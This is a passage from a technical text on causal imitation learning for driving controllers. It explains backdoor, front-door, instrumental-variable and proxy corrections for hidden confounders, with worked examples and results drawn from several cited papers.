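The test can also show that a missing cue does no harm. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a driver who responds to a car horn that the log omits. The traffic ahead, behind and to the side is represented by three values, each 0 or 1, and the horn sounds when an odd number of them are 1. A controller with cameras on all sides can work out whether the horn is sounding and match the driver's perfect score. Without the side cameras, every policy averages 0.5.

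Recording the causes of a cue can be as good as recording the cue. For example, a horn doesn't have to be predictable from the camera footage, as long as the other causes of honking don't separately affect the outcome. If a driver honks because they have seen ice that the cameras don't show, the footage is not enough, because the ice also affects the outcome.

### The diagram comes from outside the log

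The main objection to this approach is that someone has to supply the diagram. Kumor and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and consider it unavoidable when variables are hidden.

The test's result depends on the diagram, as the two worlds with identical logs in the earlier road example show. In the world without a hidden variable, the recorded state passes the test, and the clone fails 2.5% of the time, just as the drivers do. In the world where drivers respond to a slick surface, nothing passes, and the clone fails 15% of the time. An engineer who drew the first diagram while living in the second world would get a false guarantee and could not detect the error from the log.

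A log can sometimes rule out a diagram. The standard model in reinforcement learning implies that a driver's action, given the current state, doesn't depend on the previous state and action. A log that violates this constraint shows that the model's diagram is wrong, though satisfying the constraint doesn't prove the diagram right. *Learning Human Driving Behaviors with Sequential Causal Imitation Learning* (Ruan and Di, 2022) proposes a more general diagram for human driving, partly to drop this constraint.

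A diagram's strongest claims are its missing arrows, because each one means that one variable has no direct influence on another. An engineer who is unsure whether an arrow belongs can add it and repeat the test. Adding an arrow never makes the test easier to pass, so if a set of inputs still passes, that result doesn't depend on whether the arrow belongs. But engineers can only check influences this way if someone has thought of them.

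### Why an extra input can make the clone worse

Kumor and colleagues note that most work on imitation gives the learner every input available at the time of the action. That is the right choice in the horn example, but in other cases it can introduce an error.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrate this with an extended highway example. The log now contains the speed of the car ahead and whether a car on the left brakes. The tail light of the car ahead, which the log omits, influences both the driver's action and the left car's braking. The weather, which is also missing, influences the left car's braking and the outcome. The resulting path is

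action ← tail light → left car brakes ← weather → outcome

The tail light and the weather are unrelated unless we know whether the left car braked, so the driver's action alone carries no information about the weather. If the left car braked although no tail light was on, bad weather becomes a more likely explanation.

If a clone receives the left car's braking as an input, its actions will depend on that braking, because the braking helps to predict what the driver did. But the braking also depends on the weather, so the clone's actions vary with the weather in a way that the driver's never did, and the outcomes change.

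In a synthetic experiment on this diagram, one imitator was trained on only the speed of the car ahead and another on both inputs. The distance between each imitator's outcomes and the expert's is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all possible outcomes, so 0 means identical and 2 means no overlap. The distance was 0.0018 with the single correct input and 0.2937 with both.

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A traveller at a junction can take an exposed route, which succeeds only in calm weather, or a sheltered one, which succeeds three times in four whatever the weather. Wind blows a quarter of the time. The expert can't detect it and takes whichever route it is facing, which is the sheltered one two times in three. The imitator doesn't know which way it is facing, but it has a compass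 whose reading the wind reverses.

| Policy | Success, wind 25% of the time | Success, wind 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.750 | 0.583 |
| Clone that ignores the compass | 0.750 | 0.583 |
| Clone that uses the compass | 0.721 | 0.517 |
| Always the expert's likeliest action, given the compass | 0.688 | 0.396 |

The expert takes the exposed route a third of the time in both wind and calm. The published probabilities imply that the clone with the compass takes it about 45% of the time in wind and 30% in calm. Its overall frequency is right, but it takes the exposed route too often in wind, when that route fails.

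In the original weather, the loss is small enough to miss in a noisy evaluation. Tagor and colleagues also prove that giving more weight to certain recorded situations, a common way to make imitation robust, cannot correct the mistake. The compass helps predict the expert's action in every situation, so every such weighting still favours the policy that follows the compass.

### When the numbers allow what the diagram does not

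The π-backdoor criterion uses only the diagram. A log also contains frequencies, and with these we can sometimes find a policy that matches the driver even though the diagram alone does not guarantee one. Zhang and colleagues call this practical imitability.

In the paper's example, the test fails because a hidden variable W influences both the driver's action A and the outcome Y. The action affects the outcome only through an intermediate result M, and the log records A, M and Y. Each variable is 0 or 1, and the outcome is good when M differs from W. W is 1 in 90% of cases, and M equals A in 90% of cases. The driver tries to choose the opposite of W and succeeds 90% of the time. The outcome is good if the driver succeeds and M equals A, or if neither happens, so the driver's score is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

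A controller that always chooses A = 0 picks the opposite of W whenever W is 1, which is also 90% of the time, so it also scores 0.82. An engineer can calculate this score without observing W, because the front-door formula (explained in the next section) gives the effect of each action from the recorded A, M and Y.

Ordinary cloning does worse here than the controller that matches the driver's results, even though the clone behaves more like the driver. The driver chose A = 0 in 82% of cases, so the clone does too, and its average score in those cases is 0.82. It chooses A = 1 in the other 18%, where its average score is only 0.18. Its overall average is therefore 0.82 × 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.18, or about 0.70.

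Whether the method works depends on how good the driver is, because drivers who make better use of a hidden cue are harder to match. If the driver picked the opposite of W only 70% of the time, the driver's score would be 0.66, and the controller could match it by choosing A = 0 three quarters of the time. At 95%, the driver's score would be 0.86, which no controller without access to W could reach.

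The example relies on a recorded outcome. When the log omits Y, a surrogate may take its place. A surrogate S is a recorded variable, or a set of them, that carries all of the action's influence on Y and shares no hidden cause with Y that would spoil the comparison. Then

P(Y | do(π)) = Σ_S P(Y | S) · P(S | do(π))

Any policy that gives S the same distribution as the drivers did also gives Y the same distribution, even though nobody knows P(Y | S). For instance, suppose the logs don't record whether passengers felt uneasy (Y), but a manoeuvre affects their unease only through the car's peak deceleration (S). A controller could then match the drivers' distribution of peak deceleration instead. This fails if passengers also feel uneasy because they saw the hazard that made the driver brake.

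For a surrogate with two values, the engineer solves one linear equation for how often to take each action. The full procedure searches for a surrogate and a group of policies whose effect on it the engineer can determine from the log. Sometimes the search succeeds only for policies that ignore certain recorded inputs. In a test with images of handwritten digits as the intermediate result, the distance from the expert's outcomes was 0.0634 with this procedure and 0.1900 with plain cloning. This shows that the calculation can work with images, but the test did not involve driving.

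### Several actions in a row

A manoeuvre such as a merge takes several actions, and an action that passes the test on its own may fail as part of a sequence. An older rule, the sequential backdoor criterion, determines when data are enough to calculate the effect of a planned sequence of actions. Kumor and colleagues show that meeting this criterion doesn't guarantee successful imitation.

Their counterexample has two hidden coins, each 0 or 1. The driver sees the first coin and copies it in the first action. The log then records 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match, and the driver's second action copies that value. The outcome is good if the two actions and the second coin add up to an even number. This always happens when the driver is in charge, because each coin is in effect counted twice.

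An imitator can't see the first coin and has to guess. At the second action, it can tell whether the coins differ but not what either one shows, so its chance of a good outcome is one half. The inputs still pass the older rule, because the rule's check of the first action treats the second as fixed from outside. This removes the route from the first coin through the record to the second action. That route remains open for a real imitator, because its second action depends on the record.

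The corrected test, the sequential π-backdoor criterion, works backwards from the last action:

1. Choose recorded inputs for the last action and apply the single-action test.
2. Redraw the diagram with the controller's policy in place of the driver's, so that the only arrows into the last action come from the chosen inputs.
3. Move to the action before it and apply the test in the redrawn diagram.
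4. Continue until every action has passed.

If G'_i is the diagram with all actions after A_i redrawn, then A_i passes when either of these holds:

Y ⊥ A_i | Z_i, in G'_i without the arrows out of A_i

A_i has no directed path to Y in G'_i

The second condition covers a mistake that later actions make harmless. Suppose a driver hears a siren that the log omits and slows down. An ambulance then appears, and the driver, already going slowly, pulls over. A controller that can't detect the siren has to guess when to slow down. If it learns to pull over whenever it is already going slowly, that guess will determine its next action, much as in the self-delusion described earlier. If it instead learns to pull over when it sees an ambulance, the guess won't affect the outcome, provided that slowing has no other effect on it.

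Kumor and colleagues prove that the sequential criterion is necessary and sufficient, and give an algorithm that finds suitable inputs without trying every combination. They tested it on four small diagrams, generating 10,000 random worlds for each and measuring how far the imitator's average outcome was from the expert's.

| Diagram | Inputs chosen by the sequential test | All recorded inputs | Recorded inputs the expert used |
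|---|---|---|---|
| One input is misleading | 0.04% | 0.13% | 0.05% |
| A necessary input is one the expert did not use | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.20% |
| A later action can correct an earlier one | 0.04% | 0.26% | 0.27% |
| Not imitable | No policy offered | 0.19% | 0.19% |

These errors are tiny compared with the loss of half the score in the constructed examples. In random worlds, choosing the wrong inputs did little harm on average, although the results varied widely between worlds. The criterion protects against the worst case, and the simulations do not show how close real driving comes to that case.

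A second simulation used continuous data from highD, which the researchers altered to fit an adversarial diagram. The experiment therefore can't show whether the diagram describes German motorways. The policy based on the sequential test came close to the expert's performance, while the other choices of inputs gave biased results.

### Tests on human driving data

Ruan and Di propose a diagram for driving in general. In it, vehicle lights and the driver's skill influence the driver's actions, a slippery road influences both the recorded state and the outcome, and the driver's previous action influences the next one. In a numerical example, an imitator that uses only the current state scores 0.5, while the demonstrator scores 1.

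The current state causes trouble for the same reason as the braking car on the left. Both the previous action and the slippery road affect it, so conditioning on the state alone makes the action and the road condition related. Adding the previous state and action to the inputs breaks that connection. Earlier sections described planners that became worse when given their own history. History helps here because, in this diagram, the previous action actually influences the driver's next one, and no lasting hidden condition affects both the driver's actions and the outcome.

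Ruan and Di report that their method significantly outperformed non-causal imitation on a synthetic car-following dataset and on recordings of real highway driving. They also note that the real drivers' reward function is inaccessible, so the highway test cannot directly confirm that the controller earned the same reward as the drivers.

A more serious limitation for safety is that the diagram leaves out drivers who respond to how slippery the road is, such as one who brakes because it feels icy. In its formula, the driver's action depends on the previous action, the driver's skill, the recorded state and the lights. Adding an arrow from the slippery road to the action would create a hidden confounder, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

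*Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends the approach to methods that infer the driver's aims. In one example, the horn and the wind are unrecorded, and every recorded combination of state and action has a perfect score. A reward function that values all actions equally fits this log, but the resulting policy scores 0.5 on average.

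They also took speeds and accelerations from highD and generated the outcome with their own formula. Cloning from the correct inputs matched the expert, while standard cloning and standard inverse reinforcement learning did not. The causal version of inverse reinforcement learning beat the expert, but it was given the information that the expected reward only rises or only falls as its inputs increase. Without such outside knowledge, a clone reproduces its driver's faults. It will tailgate as often as the driver did and still meet the criterion for success.

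### Longer tasks

A drive may involve thousands of decisions, and the set of inputs that the sequential test selects can grow with every step. Tagor and colleagues shorten the calculation by solving a diagram of only a few steps and reusing the answer throughout the task. This is valid if hidden influences reach back no more than a fixed number of steps and the diagram has the same structure at every step. They argue that physics simulators naturally meet both conditions. A road that stays icy for a whole trip fails the first condition, because the same ice affects the drive from the first minute to the last.

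They combined this shortcut with two existing methods, SQIL and IQ-Learn, which learn from the expert's recorded steps and from the controller's own practice. A simulated ant had to find its way through a maze in up to 1,000 steps, and a simulated humanoid in up to 2,000. Hidden wind pushed the ant and disturbed its compass, while hidden tremors shook the humanoid and disturbed its vibration sensor. The causal methods excluded the disturbed sensor, and the standard methods used every input. The wind and tremors behaved differently in testing than in training.

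| Maze | Expert | Cloning, all inputs | Cloning, selected inputs | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 87.6% | 0.0% | 77.9% | 90.7% | 84.3% |
| Ant, large | 55.9% | 0.0% | 39.8% | 45.0% | 58.9% |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8% | 5.4% | 10.4% | 24.7% | 19.1% |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Averaged over the four mazes, Causal SQIL reached the goal about 91% as often as the expert, cloning from selected inputs 74% as often, and cloning from all inputs 6% as often. In the largest humanoid maze, nearly everything failed, and the differences are too small to mean much. Even with selected inputs, ordinary cloning still drifted off course on long routes, where small errors add up.

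These results depended on the change in the hidden conditions. Before the change, SQIL, IQ-Learn and an adversarial method performed about equally well with and without the disturbed sensor. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether a controller depends on a sensor that becomes misleading in new conditions. That is a different problem from driving the same streets in the same weather without knowing what the drivers knew. Tagor and colleagues also acknowledge that the ant's hidden orientation violates the full condition for imitability, so the success rates are evidence that the method can work when its guarantee does not apply.

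### Matching the drivers' accidents

How much safety a guarantee provides depends on the choice of Y. Ruan and Di require the imitator to match the expert's average total reward. Suppose a fast, safe trip scores 1, a slow, safe trip scores 0.9 and a crash scores 0. A driver who is always slow and safe averages 0.9, but so does a controller that is fast and safe on nine of every ten trips and crashes on the other.

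Zhang and colleagues' definition is stricter, since it requires the whole distribution of Y to match. If Y is the trip's score, this requirement would reveal the difference between the two. But if Y is travel time, even a perfect match does not limit how often the car collides. The same inputs can pass the test for one outcome and fail it for another. For example, a patch of ice too short to affect travel time may still cause the car to leave the road. An engineer who cares about collisions has to include them in Y and repeat the test.

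Even then, the guarantee assumes that the engineer knows P(A | Z) exactly, and a finite log gives only an estimate. In Kumor and colleagues' simulations, the average error with the right inputs was about 0.04 percentage points, which they attributed to sampling. An error that small hardly matters for comfort or travel time, but if the outcome were a collision, it would mean 400 more or fewer collisions per million attempts.

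## Correcting the estimate with other recorded variables

A clone that matches its drivers' outcomes has accidents as often as they do. To do better, a controller needs the deployment statistics, and one or two more recorded variables can sometimes supply them. These variables may be mediators, instruments or proxies. A mediator lies on the path from the action to its result. An instrument changes what drivers do, or the situation they face, for reasons unrelated to the hidden variable. A proxy is a noisy indication of the hidden variable.

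All three still require outside knowledge, because each relies on an assumption about what influences the extra variable. Researchers have tested the mediator and instrument methods below in simulations and, in one case, on ride-hailing records. How well they would work on driving logs is an open question.

### A mediator between the pedal and the road

The earlier road is slick half the time, and drivers keep speed half the time when it is dry and never when it is slick. A is now the driver's choice of pedal, with A = 1 for keeping speed and A = 0 for slowing down. Suppose the log also records M, the pressure that reaches the wheels, with M = 1 for drive pressure and M = 0 for brake pressure.

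The linkage between the driver's choice, A, and the pedal pressure, M, is unreliable. Choosing to keep speed produces drive pressure 90% of the time, and choosing to slow down produces it 10% of the time, whatever the surface. The choice affects safety only through the pressure, so M replaces A in the earlier table of outcomes. Drive pressure is safe with probability 1 on a dry road and 0.1 on a slick one. Brake pressure is safe with probability 0.9 on a dry road and 1 on a slick one. The linkage is invented, and the pedals in a roadworthy car fail far less often.

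In 10,000 such moments, the log would contain the following:

| Driver's choice | Pressure delivered | Moments | Safe | Safe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | Drive | 2,250 | 2,250 | 1.00 |
| Keep speed | Brake | 250 | 225 | 0.90 |
| Slow down | Drive | 750 | 300 | 0.40 |
| Slow down | Brake | 6,750 | 6,525 | 0.967 |

The logged safe rate for keeping speed is 2,475 out of 2,500, or 0.99. The front-door formula corrects it:

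P(X' | X, do(A)) = Σ_M P(M | X, A) · Σ_A' P(A' | X) · P(X' | X, M, A')

Here A' runs over the choices that drivers made in the log. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find how safe drive pressure is overall. Drivers chose to keep speed in a quarter of moments and to slow down in the rest, so the rate is 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.55.
2. Do the same for brake pressure: 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.967 = 0.95.
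3. Combine the two according to how often each pressure follows the action. Keeping speed gives 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.59.

This is the true rate, because keeping speed is safe with probability 0.99 on a dry road and 0.19 on a slick one, which averages 0.59. For slowing down, the formula gives 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.91. The logged rate is also 0.91, because with these numbers slowing down is equally safe on both surfaces. The correction therefore reverses the log's ranking, which favoured keeping speed by 0.99 to 0.91.

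The correction gets its information from the 750 moments in which the driver chose to slow down but the car did not. Of these, 500 were on a slick road, and 450 of those ended in failure. No driver in the log chose to keep speed on a slick road, but the faulty linkage produced some cases in which the car kept its speed there. The correction therefore works even though the drivers' choices lack overlap, provided that every value of the mediator remains possible after each choice.

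### What real brakes do to the assumptions

Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Policy Confidence Interval Estimation with Confounded Markov Decision Process*, set out the conditions for using this formula at every step of a long task:

- The mediator carries the action's entire effect on what happens next.
- Nothing hidden influences both the action and the mediator.
- Once X and A are known, nothing hidden influences both the mediator and the outcome.

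Since the road surface W already influences the action and the outcome, the last two conditions mean that it must not influence the mediator.

Brake pressure fails the first condition because pressing the pedal also switches on the brake lamps, which warn the driver behind regardless of the brake pressure. Antilock braking makes it fail the other two. The system releases the brakes when a wheel starts to lock, which happens sooner on ice, so the road surface affects the pressure directly.

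In the example, suppose the log counts released brakes as M = 1, and we change only how often the brakes are released when a driver chooses to slow down on a slick road. The true safe rate for keeping speed remains 0.59.

| M = 1 after choosing to slow on a slick road | Front-door estimate for keeping speed |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.82 |
| 10%, as on a dry road | 0.59 |
| 30% | 0.47 |

Antilock braking would raise the figure, as in the last row, and make the estimate too pessimistic. The first row could arise if drivers who feel ice check that the car is slowing and press the brake again if it isn't. The estimate is then 23 percentage points too optimistic, even though the engineer has applied the formula correctly.

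A very reliable pedal causes a different problem, because the formula needs data from moments with A = 0 and M = 1. If the pedal always produced the intended pressure, the log would have no such moments. With a failure rate of 0.1%, 10,000 moments would include only seven or eight of them.

A more promising mediator might come from remote driving, where a person operates the car over a radio link. The operator's command would be the action, and the command the car carries out would be the mediator, since delays and lost messages can make the two differ. But heavy rain can weaken the radio signal as well as the tyres' grip, so even this mediator would need checking.

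### Applying the correction over a whole trip

Shi and colleagues estimate how well a new policy would do over many decisions. They assume the hidden variable is memoryless, which rules out ice that lasts for the whole trip. The front-door formula then applies at each step, and chaining the steps gives the policy's long-run value.

They combine two ways of making the calculation. The direct method learns the expected future reward for each combination of state, action and mediator, then averages as in the front-door formula. The other method reweights what happened in the log. For a new policy π, the weight for each recorded step is

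ρ(X, A, M) = Σ_a π(a | X) · P(M | X, a) / P(M | X, A)

For a policy that always keeps speed, moments when the driver chose to slow down get a weight of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 if the car kept its speed and 1/9 if it braked. All other moments get a weight of 1. The safe total is 2,250 + 225 + 9 × 300 + 6,525 / 9 = 5,900 out of 10,000, which is 0.59 again. If the linkage failed only 0.1% of the time, the weight of 9 would become 999, and a few rare moments would dominate the estimate. Over a longer trip, the method also weights each state by how often the new policy would reach it relative to how often it appears in the log.

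The combined estimator is robust to some errors. It needs a correct model of the mediator, and it must also be right about either the weights on the states or both the expected rewards and the drivers' action frequencies. The method also produces a confidence interval.

In simulations, the bias of the combined estimator shrank as the data grew, while an estimator that ignored confounding stayed biased. Adding the mediator to the recorded state didn't help the standard methods, which remained badly biased and whose 95% intervals missed the true value too often.

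Shi and colleagues also analysed a week of orders from a ride-hailing company that offered some customers a 20% coupon. Staff sometimes intervened during storms or concerts, but the data don't record these events. The mediator was the final discount, which depended on the coupon and the company's other promotions. They compared a rule that favours areas with many idle drivers with one that gives coupons at random. They estimated that the targeted rule was ahead by 0.63, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 1.23. A standard method that ignores hidden confounding put it behind by 0.96, with an interval from −2.07 to 0.14.

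Nobody knows the true difference, and the positive estimate is supported partly by the researchers' expectation that the targeted rule would do better. The assumptions are easy to defend in this setting because customers see only the final discount and the company calculates it without reference to the hidden causes. They are harder to defend for a car, because how it brakes depends on the road. Jing and Nakahira nevertheless use this method to estimate risk in their safety certificate.

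### Earlier states as instruments

An instrument Z helps estimate the effect of one variable on another when a hidden variable affects both. Z must be related to the supposed cause, unrelated to the hidden variable, and able to affect the result only through that cause.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) uses instruments to recover the driver's own rule, in which the state causes the action. The hidden influence is a disturbance that persists from one step to the next, such as sticky brakes. It changes one action, and through that action the next state, but it also changes the next action directly. The log therefore contains a relation between state and action that the driver never intended.

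A small invented example shows the size of the effect. Let X be how far the car is above the driver's preferred speed, in km/h. At each step, the driver tries to remove half the excess, but a random error U affects both the current change in speed and the next one:

A_t = −0.5 · X_t + U_t + U_{t−1}

X_{t+1} = X_t + A_t

If the errors have variance 1, in the long run X has variance 4 and covariance −1 with A. Ordinary regression therefore estimates the driver's rule as −1/4 = −0.25, half the true strength. A clone with this rule would correct its speed too weakly and, with the same sticky brakes, double the variance of the speed error from 4 to 8.

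The previous state, X_{t−1}, comes before both errors in A_t, so it is unrelated to them. Its covariance is 3 with the current state and −1.5 with the current action. Dividing −1.5 by 3 gives −0.5, the coefficient in the driver's true rule.

For rules that are not linear, the same idea becomes a requirement that the policy's errors average zero for every value of the earlier state:

E[A_t − π(X_t) | X_{t−1}] = 0

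Swamy and colleagues give two algorithms for finding such a policy. DoubIL trains an ordinary clone, uses it in a simulator to generate a new next state from each earlier state, and trains a second policy to predict the recorded action from the generated state. The generated state contains new random errors, which no longer match those in the recorded action. ResiduIL needs no simulator. It trains a network to predict the policy's errors from the earlier state, and adjusts the policy until the network can no longer do so.

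Both algorithms did better than behaviour cloning on a simulated lunar lander and two walking robots, and with enough data they nearly matched the expert on the robots. Swamy and colleagues also show that, when the assumptions hold, subtracting the corrected policy's action from the clone's gives the average hidden disturbance in each state. In the sticky-brake example, at 2 km/h above the preferred speed, the clone slows by 0.5 km/h and the corrected policy by 1 km/h, so the average disturbance is 0.5 km/h. A large gap between the two policies in a given state can therefore be a sign of confounding there.

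### When the driver sees one hidden influence but not another

A driver usually knows more than the log about some things and no more than the log about others. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, include both. Their example is an airline's pricing staff, who know about seasonal demand that the data omit but don't know the current operating costs, which also affect the final price. In driving, W could be a wet surface that the driver notices, and U a gust of wind or sticky brakes. The recorded action is

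A_t = π_b(X_t, W_t) + U_t

where π_b(X_t, W_t) is now the action the driver intends, not a probability. Shao and colleagues assume that U adds to this action and that disturbances k steps apart are independent. They call k the noise horizon. The history up to k steps ago, h_{t−k}, can then serve as an instrument.

The controller cannot observe W, so the method aims for the average action the driver would intend given the full history h_t. The policy has to satisfy

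E[A_t − π(h_t) | h_{t−k}] = 0

The algorithm, DML-IL, first trains a model to generate the most recent k steps of a history from the earlier steps. It then trains the policy on these generated histories, because the disturbances in a recorded history are connected to the recorded action. The older part of the history still carries information about W.

Shao and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward the controller can lose compared with the expert over T steps:

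loss ≤ T² · (c · ε · ν(k) + 2δ)

Here ε is the remaining training error, ν(k) measures how weak the instrument is, and c measures how sensitive the noisy actions are to small changes in the policy. The term δ is an upper bound on how much about W remains unknown given the history. More data can reduce ε, but δ depends on the environment and the driver. If there is no W to infer, δ is zero and the formula reduces to the one Swamy and colleagues proved.

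The T² factor makes the guarantee weak on long trips. If each step's reward lies between −1 and 1, the total rewards of two policies can't differ by more than 1,000 over 500 steps. The bound improves on that limit only if the part in brackets is below 0.004.

The experiments used 40 demonstrations of 500 steps each, in a simple ticket-pricing simulation and with three simulated robots. The robots had to match a changing target speed that the expert knew but the log omitted, while random disturbances affected states and actions. DML-IL earned the most reward of the learned policies. ResiduIL corrected for the disturbances but could not infer W. Ordinary cloning learned little with or without history, which suggests that history doesn't help unless the method also corrects for the disturbances.

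These tests made W relatively easy to infer. The researchers divided the robot's recorded movement by the target speed, so its past positions contained information about the target. The networks also received past states but not past actions. A policy that received past actions could still suffer from self-delusion.

### How far back is far enough

The analyst has to supply the noise horizon. In the sticky-brake example, suppose each error affects three actions instead of two. The previous state now shares an error with the current action, and using it as the instrument gives a rule of −0.34. Using the state two steps back gives the correct −0.5, but its correlation with the current state is only 0.56, compared with 0.84 for the previous state. Older states are less likely to share an error with the current action, but their weaker correlation with the current state means the estimate needs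 more data.

Shao and colleagues tested what happens when the engineer chooses too short a horizon. The true horizon was 10 steps, and the expert earns a reward of 1 without disturbances.

| Horizon given to DML-IL | Reward, simulated robot (Half Cheetah) | Reward, ticket pricing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

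The robot's reward hardly changes as the horizon shrinks to 6, then halves at 5. An engineer who tried only a few horizons of 6 or slightly more would get stable results and could easily feel reassured without knowing about the drop.

In *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025) try to find the horizon from the log. One of their motivating examples is a driver whose distraction lasts through several encounters with other traffic. For each earlier state, starting with the most recent, they fit a rule whose errors average zero for every value of that state, then test whether the errors are fully independent of it. A state that is a valid instrument passes the test, and under certain assumptions an invalid one fails.

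If all relationships are linear and the random errors are normally distributed, every earlier state passes the test, whether or not it is valid. The faulty rule of −0.34 would pass, for example, because fitting it already removes all correlation between its errors and the previous state, and for normally distributed errors no correlation means independence. The test therefore requires some non-normal variation in linear problems and a different technical condition in nonlinear ones.

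In simulations where disturbances affected between three and seven steps, the test eventually selected the right state more than 80% of the time in the lunar lander task and about 90% of the time with two robots. Policies that used the selected state also did better than DoubIL and ResiduIL, which always used the previous state.

Shao and colleagues say that data generally cannot establish whether an instrument is valid. Zeng and colleagues' result is compatible with this because it depends on assumptions that the log can't fully confirm. A small log adds another risk, because the procedure accepts the first state for which it detects no dependence, and weak dependences are hard to detect in little data.

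Earlier states can't help with a disturbance that lasts the whole trip, because no recorded state predates it.

### Instruments for the effect of an action

Even after recovering the driver's rule, we still have to estimate how dangerous an action is. An instrument can be used for this only if it changes the driver's action and affects the outcome in no other way. Jing and Nakahira cite several methods that use instruments to estimate the value of actions.

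The driver's destination might qualify, because a driver whose exit is 300 metres away has to change lane now, while one going further does not, and the exit has no effect on the tyres. But people who use that exit may know the road better, and if it leads to a ski resort, they may also meet more ice.

Even a perfect instrument can give a misleading estimate. Suppose a navigation app tells a random half of drivers that they are running late. On the earlier road, without the unreliable pedals, the message raises the share who keep speed on dry surfaces from 25% to 75%. On slick surfaces, nobody keeps speed, with or without the message. Across both surfaces, the share keeping speed rises from 12.5% to 37.5% and the safe rate from 96.25% to 98.75%. The usual calculation divides the change in safety by the change in behaviour, 2.5 points by 25, which gives an estimate that keeping speed raises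 the safe rate by 10 percentage points, but for a controller that can't perceive the surface, keeping speed lowers the safe rate by 40 points.

The message is random, so it is unrelated to the surface, and it affects safety only through the driver's choice. But it changed choices only on dry roads, so the calculation gives the action's effect on dry roads. This would be harmless if the hidden condition added a fixed amount to the risk of every action, but ice changes how much difference the action makes. Swamy et al. and Shao et al. likewise assume that the disturbance adds to the driver's action, and say that without this assumption only bounds are possible.

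### Two noisy traces of the road

A car without a friction sensor may still record signs of a slippery road, such as a slight wheel slip a moment ago or wipers that are on. Neither sign is reliable on its own, but together they can sometimes correct the estimate exactly. Shi and colleagues cite Tennenholtz and colleagues for using signs like these as proxies in sequences of decisions with few possible states, and Bennett and Kallus for extending the approach to more general problems.

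Let V be recent wheel slip and R be wiper use. The wipers must not affect the outcome except through their connection with the hidden condition. The slip must not depend on the wipers or on the driver's current action once the condition is fixed. The method looks for a function h of the slip that reproduces the logged outcome at every wiper setting:

P(X' | X, A, R) = Σ_V h(V, A, X) · P(V | X, A, R), for every value of R

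Averaging h over all moments, whatever the driver did, then gives the corrected rate:

P(X' | X, do(A)) = Σ_V h(V, A, X) · P(V | X)

To see this work, go back to the road without unreliable pedals and let drivers keep speed in 10% of slick moments. This supplies the overlap that the method needs. The logged safe rate for keeping speed is then 0.85, and the true rate is 0.55. Suppose the wheels slip in 10% of dry moments and 70% of slick ones, and drivers use their wipers in 20% of dry moments and 80% of slick ones. Among 10,000 moments, drivers keep speed in 3,000:

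| Wipers | Slip | No slip | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 330 | 570 | 540 |
| Off | 270 | 1,830 | 2,010 |

Write h_1 for the value of h with slip and h_0 for the value without it. The two rows give two equations:

330 · h_1 + 570 · h_0 = 540

270 · h_1 + 1,830 · h_0 = 2,010

The solution is h_1 = −0.35 and h_0 = 1.15. Only averages of these values are meaningful, and the values themselves aren't probabilities. The wheels slip in 40% of all 10,000 moments, so the corrected rate is 0.4 × (−0.35) + 0.6 × 1.15 = 0.55.

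Treating slip and wiper use as ordinary recorded inputs means comparing only moments with the same readings of both, then averaging. This gives an estimate of 0.71. The method removes only about half of the error because some slick moments still look dry on both measures.

The method needs a property called completeness. Informally, any difference between hidden conditions has to show up at some wiper setting. Formally, if g is any function of W, then

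Σ_W g(W) · P(W | X, A, R) = 0 for every R only if g(W) = 0 for every W

If the number of hidden conditions is finite, the wiper signal must have at least as many settings as there are conditions. The slip measurement must also distinguish the conditions, or there may be no suitable h. An on–off wiper signal can be enough for dry and slick roads, but not for dry, wet and icy ones. For example, the wipers are off on a clear night with black ice, just as they are on a dry road. We cannot verify completeness from the log, because we cannot tell from it how many conditions W has.

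A weak relationship between wiper use and slick roads also makes the estimate unreliable. If drivers used their wipers in 45% of dry moments and 55% of slick ones, those who kept their speed would slip 22% of the time with wipers on and 18% with them off. The two equations would be nearly the same, so small sampling errors could greatly change the answer.

Wiper use and wheel slip are both flawed proxies for grip. Wipers improve the driver's view, which directly affects crash risk. Wheel slip depends on how hard the driver has been braking, and careful drivers brake gently on ice, so it would have to be measured before the decision and under comparable braking.

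When ice lasts for a whole trip, it breaks the memoryless assumption that Shi and colleagues use, and no earlier state can serve as an instrument. Proxies have one advantage in this case, which is that the ice has more time to affect the recorded data. Bennett and Kallus address problems in which part of the state stays hidden from one step to the next.

| Correction | Main assumption | Driving candidate | What breaks it |
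|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | It carries the action's whole effect, and the hidden condition does not influence it | Brake or drive pressure; the command a remotely driven car carries out | Antilock braking; brake lamps; a pedal that always produces the same pressure |
| Instrument for the driver's rule | Disturbances add to the action and fade within a known number of steps | Speeds and positions from before the disturbance | Sticky brakes or fatigue that last the whole trip; too short a horizon |
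| Instrument for an action's effect | It affects the outcome only through the action, and the hidden condition does not change the action's effect | Distance to the driver's exit; a random message from a navigation app | Local knowledge of the road; drivers who ignore the message on ice |
| Two proxies | Together they distinguish every hidden condition, and drivers took the action under each one | Wiper use and earlier wheel slip | Black ice on a clear night; wipers that improve the view; slip that depends on braking |

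## Bounding the risk when it cannot be computed

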